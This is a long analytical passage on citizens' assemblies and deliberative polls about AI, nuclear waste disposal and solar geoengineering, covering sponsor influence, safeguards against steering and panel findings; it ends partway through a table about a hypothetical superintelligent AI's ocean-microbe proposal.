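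The Belgian organisers provided no briefing at the start, but they shared a list of books and films that included science fiction and works by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. In one session, a member pointed out that speakers kept mentioning the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. A moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else, although the expert later briefly mentioned the subject.

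Most worryingly, the Belgian organisers thought members had become too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the speakers for the last one. They described this as restoring balance, but Petit and Oleart report that no expert had directly attacked AI. Organisers who adjust the balance of speakers in response to members' opinions seem to have a preferred outcome in mind.

Petit and Oleart conclude that the panels created an appearance of public support for policies that technology companies had already helped to shape, which they call "citizenwashing". They make a good case that the organisers restricted the discussion, but they have not shown that members would otherwise have reached different conclusions, because people may favour investment in technology for their own reasons, such as jobs. Their account also relies on the notes of two observers, who could follow only the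 French-speaking groups in Belgium. A second panel, asked whether the EU should support virtual worlds at all, would have shown how much the choice of question affected the members' conclusions.

Some narrowing of the agenda is unavoidable. The first American consensus panel chose its own questions and wrote a statement too broad for officials to use. Members can also push back, as the French convention's members did over the carbon tax. But they can refuse a topic on the agenda more easily than they can add a missing one, because they may never realise it was left out.

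### When a company pays

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) analyses projects based on deliberative democracy that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each commissioned. A company that commissions such a project can choose the question and decide which answers to act on. A government can too, but voters can remove it, while a company answers mainly to its owners.

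Meta calls its version Community Forums. Members of the public talk in small groups, question expert advisers and complete a survey. Meta says its forum on the metaverse played a direct role in its decision to offer "mute assist", which uses automatic speech detection, to people who build public spaces on its virtual-reality platform. This is some evidence that a company will act on a forum's advice, but it's a rather easy case because Meta may well have wanted such a tool anyway. A better test of the forum's influence would be whether Meta follows advice that reduces its profits.

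Outside researchers make it harder for a company to misreport what people said. Fishkin and five others wrote the analysis of Meta's forum on AI, according to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Outside researchers help less if the company has kept its most awkward question off the agenda, unless they also have the right to add their own.

Critics want more than independent analysis. In a WIRED essay, an outside expert whom Meta had consulted about manipulated media argued that such forums would need to give participants more power and be more open to be truly democratic. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes* asks whether companies' interest in deliberation is welcome or worrying while governments are trying to write rules for AI. OpenAI said in its call for grant applications that it saw these efforts as complementing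 government regulation, not replacing it. Even if that is sincere, a legislator who wants to delay a law could cite a company's forum as proof that the public has already had its say.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Organisers have several ways of answering the charge that they steered a result. Most of these are sensible, but few have direct experimental support.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Evidence |
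|---|---|---|
| Control group that does not deliberate | Mistaking the effect of outside events for the effect of taking part | Established experimental method, used in several deliberative polls |
| Random assignment to small groups | Tables of like-minded people | Little polarisation in 21 polls that used it, but no comparison with other seating |
| Confidential questionnaires | Conformity | Supported by psychological research on conformity, but hardly tested in mini-publics |
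| Advisory board with opposing views | One-sided briefings and witness lists | Good practice |
| Members' power to call witnesses | Exclusion of awkward experts | Good practice |
| Published briefings and recordings | Hidden bias and careless claims | Good practice |

A control group is the most scientifically respected of these, but it does not protect against steering. Its members have not read the briefing or heard the witnesses, so either a fair or a slanted briefing would make participants differ from them.

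An advisory board with members from opposing sides is probably more useful, because an opponent of wind farms has good reason to look for slanted sentences that a neutral reader would miss. But opponents may share an assumption. Technology companies and consumer groups, for example, might argue over every line of a briefing on virtual worlds without asking whether anyone needs them. Publishing the material lets outsiders object, and much of the South Australian hearings was streamed live online. However, the members may have finished their work by the time outsiders notice a problem.

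Experiments on these safeguards are feasible even for technical subjects. In *Deliberative Public Engagement with Science*, PytlikZillig, Hutchens and colleagues varied how people engaged with questions about nanotechnology. Deliberative polls already assign their members to small groups at random, so an organiser could give half the groups witnesses chosen by an advisory board and let the other half choose their own. If both halves reached similar conclusions, it would matter much less who picks the witnesses.

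## What have lay panels decided about artificial intelligence?

Lay panels on artificial intelligence have generally accepted it for some tasks and asked for human control over others. They have considered stroke diagnosis, parole, chatbots, glasses that record their surroundings and the software in a county's offices. Where researchers measured opinion before and after deliberation, participants usually became more favourable to AI. They may have learned something that reassured them, but some of the organisers stood to benefit from that result.

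### Different answers for different jobs

In February 2019, two 18-person citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each spent five days considering whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that makes them less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that jurors chose between three imaginary systems. System A followed rules that anyone could trace, but made more mistakes than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert and could show which factors mattered, though not how. System C used deep learning, in which software finds its own patterns in large amounts of data. It was more accurate than the expert but explained almost nothing.

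| Job | Votes for A (full explanation) | Votes for B | Votes for C (most accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Assessing offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors gave reasons that fit their votes. They thought a kidney patient mainly needs to know that there is a match, and one juror compared getting a match to winning the lottery without knowing the order of the balls. They thought a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and that having one makes it easier to challenge a decision based on biased data. In another survey, 88 per cent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but they were not asked to give up any accuracy for it.

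Jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney donor, which may have made accuracy seem more urgent. For the last two jobs, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from applicants or offenders. But a rejected applicant would probably have pushed jurors further towards explanations, so hearing from the people affected in every job might not have changed the contrast.

The two juries also repeated the same exercise unusually closely, with the same materials, presentations and facilitators. Their votes were similar on three of the four jobs. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B. The overall similarity gives some support to the idea that comparable panels reach similar answers, although most jurors had applied through a job website and were not a random sample. The Information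 Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, helped to fund the juries and used the findings in its guidance to organisations.

Norwegians also distinguished between uses of AI in a deliberative poll in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, asked them about three decisions that officials make: whom to invite to a meeting about returning to work after sick leave, where to settle refugees, and which prisoners to parole. The online event lasted five hours. While 118 people discussed AI, a control group of 89 discussed carbon capture (Arnesen, *Enhancing public sector AI*).

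The paper's supplementary material gives average support for using AI on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| Decision | AI group before | AI group after | Control group before | Control group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Settling refugees | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Parole | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Participants were more doubtful about using AI for parole than for the other two uses, both before and after deliberating. But by the end they leaned slightly towards using it for parole too.

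The stakes mattered again in a November 2025 forum, where 503 people in the United States and India considered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford ran the forum with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier tasks if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

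Neither summary gives percentages, so it is unclear how large the majorities were or how much deliberation changed them. The approval condition is also weaker than it sounds, because a user who can easily check an agent's choice of train may not be able to judge its choice of investment.

### Who should control the glasses?

Another forum that month dealt with a single product, AI glasses. Meta, which sells them, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 319 Americans online to discuss how much the glasses should do without the user's instruction. Opposition to letting the glasses decide when to record rose from 55 to 73 per cent, and support for recording only when the user says so rose from 72.5 to 85.5 per cent. Some participants made exceptions for emergencies and for people with disabilities, who might otherwise have to keep giving permission.

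The participants wanted different people to make the rules in different places. After deliberation, 80 per cent thought workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there, up from 63 per cent. Users should decide in private settings such as the home, according to 84 per cent, and 68 per cent said the same about public places. Support for having no rules in public fell from 36 to 24 per cent. The participants seem to have tried to balance the wearer's freedom against the interests of people who might not want to be recorded. But letting wearers decide in public gives bystanders little protection, a worry that several participants raised.

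The organisers then asked the same questions about a future ten years away in which many people wear AI glasses. The answers hardly differed. By the end, 83 per cent wanted users to control recording in that future, and 16 per cent supported glasses that decide for themselves, the same share as for the present. People may value user control firmly enough that a decade makes no difference. But the scenario mainly changed how common the glasses were, not what they could do, so it did little to test how people reason about the future. Some participants predicted, without being prompted, that the technology would by then handle independent recording better.

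### What participants learned

The forum on glasses included a short multiple-choice quiz, and its results are the most detailed evidence on what any of these panels learned.

| Subject of the question | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| What "frontier AI" means (the most advanced systems) | 51% | 79% |
| What AI wearables are | 46% | 60% |
| What a "hallucination" is (a false answer that sounds plausible) | 38% | 55% |
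| How AI models learn | 40% | 47% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12% | 13% |

Participants mostly learned vocabulary. The Stanford lab itself concluded that they made much less progress on how the technology works. The score on the last question was so low that either most people shared a misconception or the question confused them. The lab's report compares participants with its control group only on their starting positions, so some of the gains could come from seeing the same quiz twice.

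People do not need to know how a model learns in order to judge whether strangers should be able to record them. That knowledge is more useful when they decide whether to trust glasses that act on their own, because it is hard to judge when a system will go wrong without knowing where its behaviour comes from.

In Norway, participants rated their own knowledge instead of taking a test. On a five-point scale where 3 means "somewhat good knowledge" and 4 means "little", their average for AI improved from 3.6 to 3.2, while the control group stayed at about 3.8. They felt better informed, but the change may partly reflect greater confidence rather than greater knowledge.

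Participants' questions are another sign of understanding. Al Hleileh, who runs a technology company, spoke to the civic assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, in 2026. He told the campaign group Mehr Demokratie (*Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*) that members asked whether a system could be wrong about a particular case and not just on average, and what would happen to their data if another company bought the supplier. Both are good questions about technology that members could not have examined themselves, but they may have come from only a few alert members.

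### What citizens asked governments to do

Some recent panels have considered regulation and public services instead of products. In October 2025 the Stanford lab ran a poll on the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which regulates software that makes predictions and decisions about people, not chatbots. The poll involved 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the lab's summary, lists topics including housing, healthcare, work and companies' legal duties, but doesn't give the results. In a sample as small as Colorado's, chance alone could move a percentage by up to about 14 points, so only a large gap between Coloradans and other Americans would suggest a real difference.

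A month later, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The organisers had written to 7,000 people, of whom 734 completed a survey and 177 were willing to take part. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out the group's 20 proposals. Members called for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit the ethics of AI systems, and a tax on providers whose products cause lasting job losses. They also wanted a label certifying work as human-made.

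They also asked for long-term public funding of AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. The head of the organising team at EPFL's AI Center had given the introductory lecture, so EPFL, as host, may have influenced a proposal that could benefit it. Members nonetheless rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. They may have arrived already trusting it, because 57 per cent of people in the earlier survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies.

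The Snohomish assembly met over three weekends in May and June 2026 to consider how the county government should use AI. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that 40 residents started, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) counted 29 members. If the other 11 dropped out, those who voted were probably more motivated than the original 40 and may have differed from them in other ways.

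Members learned that the county already used AI for licence plate cameras and to help emergency call operators decide what to ask. Several were annoyed that nobody had consulted them earlier. The panel passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80 per cent support. It recommended that staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, that people always make the final decisions, and that a board including technical experts and residents oversee the systems. A proposal that the county should not use AI to replace an entire department or class of job got 79 per cent, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted.

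One group proposed switching off any system with an error rate above 15 per cent, while others preferred 5 per cent. Choosing a limit involves a value judgment about how much harm is tolerable, but one limit can't suit every use. A 5 per cent error rate might be fine for sorting emails but disastrous for emergency calls, and either figure should be compared with how often staff make the same mistakes. The county executive's office kept county employees from speaking to the assembly, to protect its independence, so members didn't hear from the people most likely to know how well the existing systems worked.

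KNKX reports that opinions moved in both directions. Hillary Moralez, who had hoped to stop the county using AI, came to see its value for translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who favoured its use, began to consider social effects he had not thought about. These are only two people's accounts, and KNKX was involved in the assembly, since its earlier reporting had helped to prompt it and its reporter answered members' questions. But the accounts illustrate how an average can hide movement from both ends towards the middle.

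Other members felt that facilitators kept cutting off discussion of data centres' effect on the environment. The facilitators said they had to focus on what the county controls, which is a fair reason, but it meant the whole assembly never properly considered the question some members cared about most. A few members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators agreed to add them as an appendix.

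### Why support for AI tends to rise

Meta's forums provide the most figures on general attitudes to AI. The first forum on generative AI, which produces text or images, took place in October 2023 with 1,545 people from four countries and 1,108 controls (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). A second, in October 2024, involved nearly 900 people from five countries and 1,033 controls (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). The forum on glasses followed in 2025. The table shows the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives.

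| Year | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 78% | 82% |
| 2023 | Spain | 66% | 75% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | United States | 50% | 54% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77% | 89% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76% | 88% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 76% | 84% |
| 2024 | India | 71% | 83% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 63% | 64% |
| 2025 | United States | 38% | 47% |

The share rose in all ten samples, which is very unlikely to be chance. But the same organisations ran all three forums in much the same way, so a slant in their approach could have produced the rise.

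Company sponsorship cannot fully explain the rise in support, because support also rose in Norway, where the national research council paid for the project (fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025) describes the wider programme). The Norwegian poll also had a better control group than most, because both groups had given up a day to discuss a technology online. Neither the open-mindedness of volunteers nor enjoyment of taking part can therefore easily explain why only the AI group changed. The cause was almost certainly something in the briefing, the experts' answers or the discussion of AI.

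It is harder to say whether learning caused the change. Support rose by about 0.9 points for each of the three decisions. If participants had judged each use separately, their support might have risen for one and fallen for another, so the even rise looks more like a change of attitude to AI in general. Learning could still explain it if participants had begun with an exaggerated fear that applied equally to all three.

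Two results are better evidence that participants did not merely absorb advertising, since a purely promotional event would be unlikely to produce them. In Meta's 2023 forum, agreement that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. In 2025, American participants became more positive about AI but turned against glasses that record without being prompted.

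Some of the rise may also come from participants trying chatbots. In 2023 the share of Americans in the forum who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60 to 71 per cent between the two surveys, and it rose in the other three countries as well. People who find that a chatbot can write a tedious letter have a good reason to say that AI benefits them, but they learned this from using the chatbot rather than from weighing arguments about policy.

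The positive-impact score combines answers about participants' everyday lives, work and personal lives, so it does not measure whether they think AI is safe or good for other people. Someone who relies on a chatbot every day could report a positive impact and still want much stricter laws. Most of the proposals in the 2023 forum were about design, such as whether a chatbot should say that it is a bot, remember past conversations or take part in a romantic relationship with a user. Participants could reject any of these features, but these proposals gave them no way to reject chatbots altogether.

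Other evidence suggests that knowing more about AI does not always make people like it. Americans had presumably become more familiar with AI between 2023 and 2025, yet the 2025 group was less positive after deliberating than the 2023 group was before. Among the Norwegian public, however, knowledge and support have risen together. The Americans who discussed human enhancement in 2008 became more worried about it, so deliberation can also reduce support for a new technology.

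The Stanford lab already has the data to check whether the people who learned most also changed their views most, as researchers did for the Manchester poll on crime. If views changed equally at every level of learning, the tone of the event or direct experience of AI would be a more likely cause. Tone may also have influenced members in Snohomish, where facilitators had them act out a call from someone having a heart attack to an AI phone operator that failed to recognize the emergency. This made a real risk vivid, but a scene in which AI caught a tired human operator's mistake might have made members more positive about AI.

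### Losing control of AI

None of these panels decided whether anyone should build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) or what risk of losing control of it would be acceptable. A less publicised panel may have, but other known exercises also dealt with more familiar matters. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* includes a Taiwanese poll on using AI to make online information more reliable. In the Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen workshop artificial intelligence in public services*, people discussed imaginary future services, such as a digital companion for pregnant women.

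The Swiss assembly came closest to the subject. In the preamble to their report, members described AI as a "good servant, bad master" and called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. Yet none of their 20 proposals sets such a limit or names anyone to enforce it. This is surprising, because 63 per cent of people in the earlier survey were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than were worried about job losses. Members wrote four proposals about work and none specifically about control. They chose their own topics, so they may have thought Switzerland could do little about the problem. They may also have lacked information, since the speakers' listed topics included computing power, data security and regulation, but not how people might lose control of an AI system.

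A University of Maryland survey asked Americans to weigh a serious danger against a military advantage, which is more than most of the AI panels had to do. Respondents were given arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. One argument for the ban was that the risk of such weapons getting out of control is too high. A treaty was favoured by 74 per cent, although majorities had also found the opposing arguments convincing. But respondents could not question a witness or discuss the choice with one another.

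## What happens when the consequences are remote, uncertain or last for millennia?

The AI panels mostly dealt with harms that would show up within a few years, such as an unfair parole decision or a missed emergency call. Panels on radioactive waste have to think much further ahead, because some of it stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years and nobody can test a container for that long. Panels on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, have no experience to draw on, because no country has tried it.

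### A store that later generations can open

In 1997 the British government refused to let Nirex, the company responsible for disposing of much of the country's radioactive waste, build an underground laboratory at Sellafield. Two years later, Nirex helped to fund a consensus conference in London, where 15 citizens met on the Danish model. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, the citizens chose 22 experts, who each spoke for five minutes and then debated with the citizens.

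The panel recommended shallow burial at a single British site. Nuclear Engineering International reports that members were unanimous that the waste "must remain accessible and monitorable", so that later generations could deal with it if somebody found a solution. *Status of the UK Programme for Management of Radioactive Waste* (Mathieson, 2000) reports that they also wanted a neutral body to manage the waste and choose the site by published criteria, and no expansion of nuclear power until the waste could be dealt with adequately. It adds that they thought the industry had earned its reputation for secrecy, though they had noticed a recent change.

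On this evidence, the demand to get the waste off the surface was the main conclusion about the hazard itself. Most of the others concerned who would look after the waste and whether the plans could be changed later. But Mathieson worked for Nirex and listed only some of the conclusions, so the panel may have said more about the hazard. The list also leaves out the word "shallow", although Nirex had been planning a deep repository.

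The Open University credits the panel with a key part in creating the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM), which the government announced in 2002. The panel probably helped, but a House of Lords committee had recommended a waste commission two months before the conference. CoRWM was also only advisory, whereas the panel had wanted a body to manage the waste.

### Weights from the public, scores from specialists

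The UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) had to recommend what to do with nearly half a million cubic metres of waste. Its report *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) describes how it involved the public. Four citizens' panels, each with 12 to 16 members, met three times. Recruiters turned away anyone who worked in the nuclear industry or belonged to an anti-nuclear group. At the second meeting, each panel spent most of a day questioning four or five specialists. Another 568 groups, such as church groups and women's institutes, worked through a discussion guide, and 1,305 pupils took part in a schools project.

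The committee tried to keep facts and values apart with a scoring method. Specialists scored each option on criteria such as safety, flexibility and the burden on later generations. Members of the public said how much each criterion mattered, and the committee used their answers to inform its own weights and to test how much different weights would change the result. An option's total is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

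where each s is a score and each w is the weight of that criterion. Suppose, with invented figures and only two criteria, that burial scores 90 for sparing later generations a burden and 20 for flexibility, while storage scores 30 and 80. With equal weights, both options total 55. Anyone who cares more about flexibility should then choose storage, and anyone who cares more about the burden should choose burial, without either of them disputing a single score.

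The real assessment used eleven criteria, and storage matched burial's overall score only after very large changes to both scores and weights. However, the assessment did not fully separate facts from values. Burial spares later generations a burden only if the waste stays contained, so a specialist who scores it highly on that criterion has already decided that it is safe. CoRWM acknowledges that the criterion was contentious for this reason.

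The citizens' panels gave more weight to flexibility and to the burden on later generations than the schools and discussion groups did. CoRWM suggests that this was because the panels had more time to deliberate, but the panels also differed from the other groups in how their members came to take part, which could explain the result too.

### Three positions and two majorities

CoRWM asked participants to choose between continued storage, a repository sealed soon after filling, and "phased" disposal, in which the repository stays open for up to 300 years. It published two totals that overlap because both include phased disposal. In the citizens' panels, 61 per cent preferred an option that kept the waste retrievable (storage or phased disposal), and 60 per cent preferred geological disposal (phased or sealed early). If these three options cover every preference, then 61 + 60 − 100, or 21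 per cent, preferred phased disposal. The other rows below use the same calculation and match CoRWM's figures to the three exercises in the order it names them.

| Exercise | Continued storage | Phased disposal | Early sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' panels | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| Discussion guide | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Schools project | 3% | 55% | 42% |

One committee member saw a majority for retrievability in these results and several others saw a majority for disposal, and both readings were correct. Phased disposal had the fewest first choices in the citizens' panels, but it was the middle option. If panel members who favoured early sealing or storage ranked phased disposal second, it would have beaten early sealing by 61 to 39 and storage by 60 to 40.

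The committee itself unanimously preferred early sealing. It thought that keeping a repository open for centuries would burden later generations, and that an open one might be hard to prove safe. But members disagreed about whether to recommend early sealing when so many participants wanted access, so they stated their preference and made no recommendation on the form of disposal. CoRWM's members still unanimously favour geological disposal, and CoRWM (2025) reports that the committee has begun to review its older position on retrievability.

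Participants were less divided about consent. The committee proposed considering only communities willing to take part for a repository, letting them withdraw up to a set point, and having elected bodies ratify each main decision. The citizens' panels considered these rules essential to the success of the rest of the package.

### Why South Australia's jury said no

South Australia considered making money by storing other countries' high-level nuclear waste. In 2016, after a royal commission had studied the idea, 52 citizens chose the issues that the state should discuss. A final jury of 328 then met for six days over three weekends. Two-thirds rejected the proposal "under any circumstances", and the other third would have pursued it on certain conditions.

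World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* summarises the majority's reasons as too little information, a lack of Aboriginal consent and a lack of confidence in the economic case. The local news site InDaily (2016) considers Aboriginal opposition a key factor that most of the media had missed, and sees the jury's report as an indictment of a generation of the state's politicians. The question of consent went back to the 1950s and 1960s, when Britain tested nuclear weapons on Aboriginal land in the state.

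Distrust and consent mattered a great deal, but jurors also doubted forecasts of how much the scheme would earn, which is a judgment about an outcome. Some of the information they lacked may also have concerned the hazard. Deliberation doesn't always turn people against nuclear projects. Korea decided to finish the Shin-Gori reactors after a public deliberation, but those reactors would supply the country's own electricity.

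The organisers gave jurors some reason for their distrust. Carson (2017), in *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, writes that the government's publicity material had seemed to promote the idea, and that jurors showed it to facilitators as proof that the decision had already been made. It is also understandable that jurors judged the process, because speakers on the first day explained how the royal commission had worked instead of what the state would build, a concrete bunker the size of a stadium several hundred metres underground.

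Some jurors also put pressure on others. Opponents of the scheme began wearing red dots on their name tags to signal "no", and the organisers noted about 30 comments from people who felt intimidated. Sessions near the end overran, leaving less time to write the report. Carson worked for newDemocracy, the foundation that oversaw the jury, so these admissions are more believable than its praise for the jury's "critical thinking". Carson now thinks that seven local juries of 40 to 50 people should have met separately before coming together. That would also have shown whether seven groups reached the same answer, which a single jury of 328 could not show. The state government dropped the plan in 2017.

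### Testing a hose and changing the sky

The best-known form of solar geoengineering would be to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet this way, so scientists are fairly confident that spraying particles would too. They are much less sure how it would affect rainfall in any particular region.

In 2010, Britain's research councils held the first public dialogue on geoengineering, with about 30 people at each of several locations. A year later, the SPICE project planned to spray water from a hose held up by a balloon, to test equipment that might one day release sunlight-reflecting particles into the stratosphere. Scientists largely agreed that the test posed no direct environmental risk. Before letting it go ahead, the research councils asked for workshops with members of the public. *Deliberating Stratospheric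 Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) reports that almost all participants would allow the test, but very few were comfortable with anyone using the particles. The project's leaders later cancelled the test.

Participants sensibly distinguished the test from long-term use of the particles. The test would have left behind only a little water, but a country that had relied on the particles for decades could not stop so easily, because the warming they had masked would return within a few years. Parkhill and Pidgeon found in their report on the workshops that participants wanted international rules to take shape during the research, before anyone was ready to use the technology. Participants also thought that funding decisions should depend on the ethics and governance of the research as well as its technical promise.

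In *Living the Global Social Experiment*, Macnaghten and Szerszynski asked focus groups to imagine the world that solar geoengineering might bring about, including its politics. Participants doubted that anyone could govern the technology democratically. People can vote against a reactor in their own district, but no country could opt out of a temperature that others had chosen. A small trial would also not show how full use would affect the monsoon. The only adequate test would be to use the technology on the whole planet for years, which explains the "experiment" in the paper's title.

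*Living the Global Social Experiment of Geoengineering*, an article on the *Global Policy* website, contrasts these focus groups with earlier dialogues, where people wanted more research. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the SPICE participants accepted research but also disliked the thought of using the results. Someone may answer a question about a hose differently from one about who would control the world's temperature without having changed their view.

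The choice of alternatives also matters. Rob Bellamy's doctoral thesis compared geoengineering with ways of cutting emissions rather than considering it alone. Geoengineering usually came out worse, and stratospheric particles did especially badly. These studies involved different people and methods, so they can't isolate the effect of framing. They do suggest that an organiser could make approval more likely by asking about a small trial and leaving out the alternatives.

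### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

People alive today can object to a nuclear waste store or a plan to cool the climate. According to IIED, an environment and development institute, Greenpeace pointed out that consensus conferences on nuclear waste cannot seek a consensus from future generations. Japanese researchers have tried to address this problem with a method called Future Design, in which some participants speak for people who will live later.

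Yoshio Kamijo and three colleagues tested the idea in a 2017 laboratory experiment. Groups of three chose between two sums of money. Taking the larger sum reduced what was available to the next group, which then faced the same choice. In some groups, the researchers asked one member to negotiate on behalf of later groups. Of the groups with such a member, 60 per cent made the sustainable choice of the smaller sum, compared with 28 per cent of those without one.

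That is a large effect for a simple change, but the experiment made the representative's role easy. The representative knew that the next group wanted more money and knew how to provide it. Some participants may also have chosen the smaller sum because the instructions implied that they should.

In 2015 and 2016, residents of Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, worked in four groups on a plan for the town up to 2060. Two groups spoke as present-day residents and two as residents of 2060, and the two sides then negotiated priorities. The present-day groups tended to start from current problems, such as care for children and the elderly. The groups speaking for 2060 were more willing to take on slow, difficult projects and to build on the town's lasting strengths, such as its landscape. The exercise showed that the role people take changes what they talk about, but nobody can yet say whether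 real residents of 2060 will agree with the people who spoke for them.

On radioactive waste, CoRWM's ethics workshop contrasted "deal with it now", which spares later people a burden they did not create, with "leave it until later", which lets them choose for themselves. A representative of future people could defend either position, because both are justified by those people's interests. A member asked to speak for the year 3000 would still have to decide whether people then would prefer safety or freedom, and guess whether they could still read the warning signs.

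No well-known mini-public has considered what risk of human extinction is acceptable. The nearest case may be a 2014 forum in which citizens in Phoenix and Boston advised NASA on its asteroid programme, including how to detect and deflect dangerous asteroids. Asteroids are a relatively easy subject, because astronomers can calculate an orbit decades ahead and participants can picture a collision.

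### Is judging the institution a change of subject?

When members cannot judge an outcome, they often seem to ask who is in charge, whether anyone can reverse the decision and who agreed to it. The cases fit this pattern fairly well, but organisers encouraged it. The SPICE workshops were part of a review of whether the research was responsible, so governance was already on the agenda, and CoRWM asked its panels about ethics and implementation. Panels on less remote subjects also ask for independent oversight, as Snohomish's assembly did for the county's software. A fair test would be to give similar groups a near and a distant version of the same hazard and compare their reasons.

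There is a good case for this way of reasoning, because a person who cannot check a prediction about rock can still check whether the people making it have hidden things before. Experts do the same. When CoRWM assessed the evidence for burial, it noted that many of the scientists worked for bodies that favoured nuclear power, so it sought out independent scientists through the learned societies. It wanted independent confirmation of what the industry's scientists said, though it did not dismiss them. CSPO (2019), a science policy centre at Arizona State University, goes further, treating the uncertainty around solar geoengineering as a reason to consult the public.

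On the other hand, distrust of the minister who chose a site doesn't affect how safely its rock would hold waste for a million years. The trust people express can also depend on small changes of wording. In DECC's *Public dialogue on geological disposal and working with communities* (2016), some participants said they would have expressed more trust if the question had named the department instead of "Government". Answers that depend on such wording are a weak basis for a decision that will last for millennia.

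Asking for a reversible decision does not avoid the facts either. Keeping a repository open is worth it only if

p × a × L > c + q × H

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5 per cent chance that later people discover a fault in the repository that they could fix if they had access, and a 50 per cent chance that they are still able to act. If fixing the fault would prevent £40 billion of harm, access is worth £1 billion. Suppose also that guarding the site costs £0.5 billion, and that there is a 2 per cent chance that war or neglect leaves it open and unguarded, causing £20 billion of harm. The guarding cost and the expected harm add up to £0.9 billion, so the repository should stay open. If the chance that later people can still act is only 40 per cent, access is worth £0.8 billion and the repository should be sealed.

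The decision can therefore depend on how competent people will be in two or three centuries, which no geologist or citizen knows. Members of the 1999 panel distrusted the institutions that handled nuclear waste, yet they chose an arrangement that would depend on such institutions for generations. They may have expected a neutral body to do better, but anyone who doubts that any institution will last has a reason to seal the waste early.

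Whether it is reasonable to refuse a proposal also depends on what happens after a refusal. South Australia's jury could say no because the waste belonged to other countries, and the state lost only a chance to earn money. Britain already had its waste, so rejecting every proposal from a distrusted body would have left the waste in surface stores, which the 1999 panel considered unacceptable. Solar geoengineering is somewhere between these cases. Nobody has to use it, but refusing it leaves people with whatever warming they have failed to prevent. Members who discuss only who would control the technology have not compared the danger of using it with the danger of that warming.

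## Does the evidence carry over to questions that no human expert understands?

Nobody can test a nuclear waste container for a hundred thousand years, but geologists know enough about rock and corrosion to explain the limits of their knowledge to a lay panel. No human could do this for a question whose relevant facts or consequences nobody can grasp or check. No known mini-public has considered such a question, so any lesson from the existing evidence is an extrapolation.

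Suppose an AI system far better at biology than any scientist proposes releasing engineered microbes into the oceans. It predicts that they would remove most of the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air, with a small chance of wrecking the marine food chain. Biologists try to follow the analysis and fail. Someone still has to decide whether the benefit is worth the risk. That is a value judgment, so a government might consider asking a citizens' assembly.

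### What the successful cases had in common

The mini-publics that reached informed judgments worked under five conditions, most of which the microbe plan would lack.

| Condition | An earlier case | The microbe plan |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts who understand the matter | Doctors explained foetal abnormalities to Ireland's assembly | Missing by definition |
| Rival experts who can expose each other's mistakes | A sociologist made Danish economists defend their discount rates | Missing among humans, though rival AI systems might partly replace them |
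| A short list of options | British Columbia's members compared two alternatives to first past the post | The AI system can write one, but nobody can tell what it left out |
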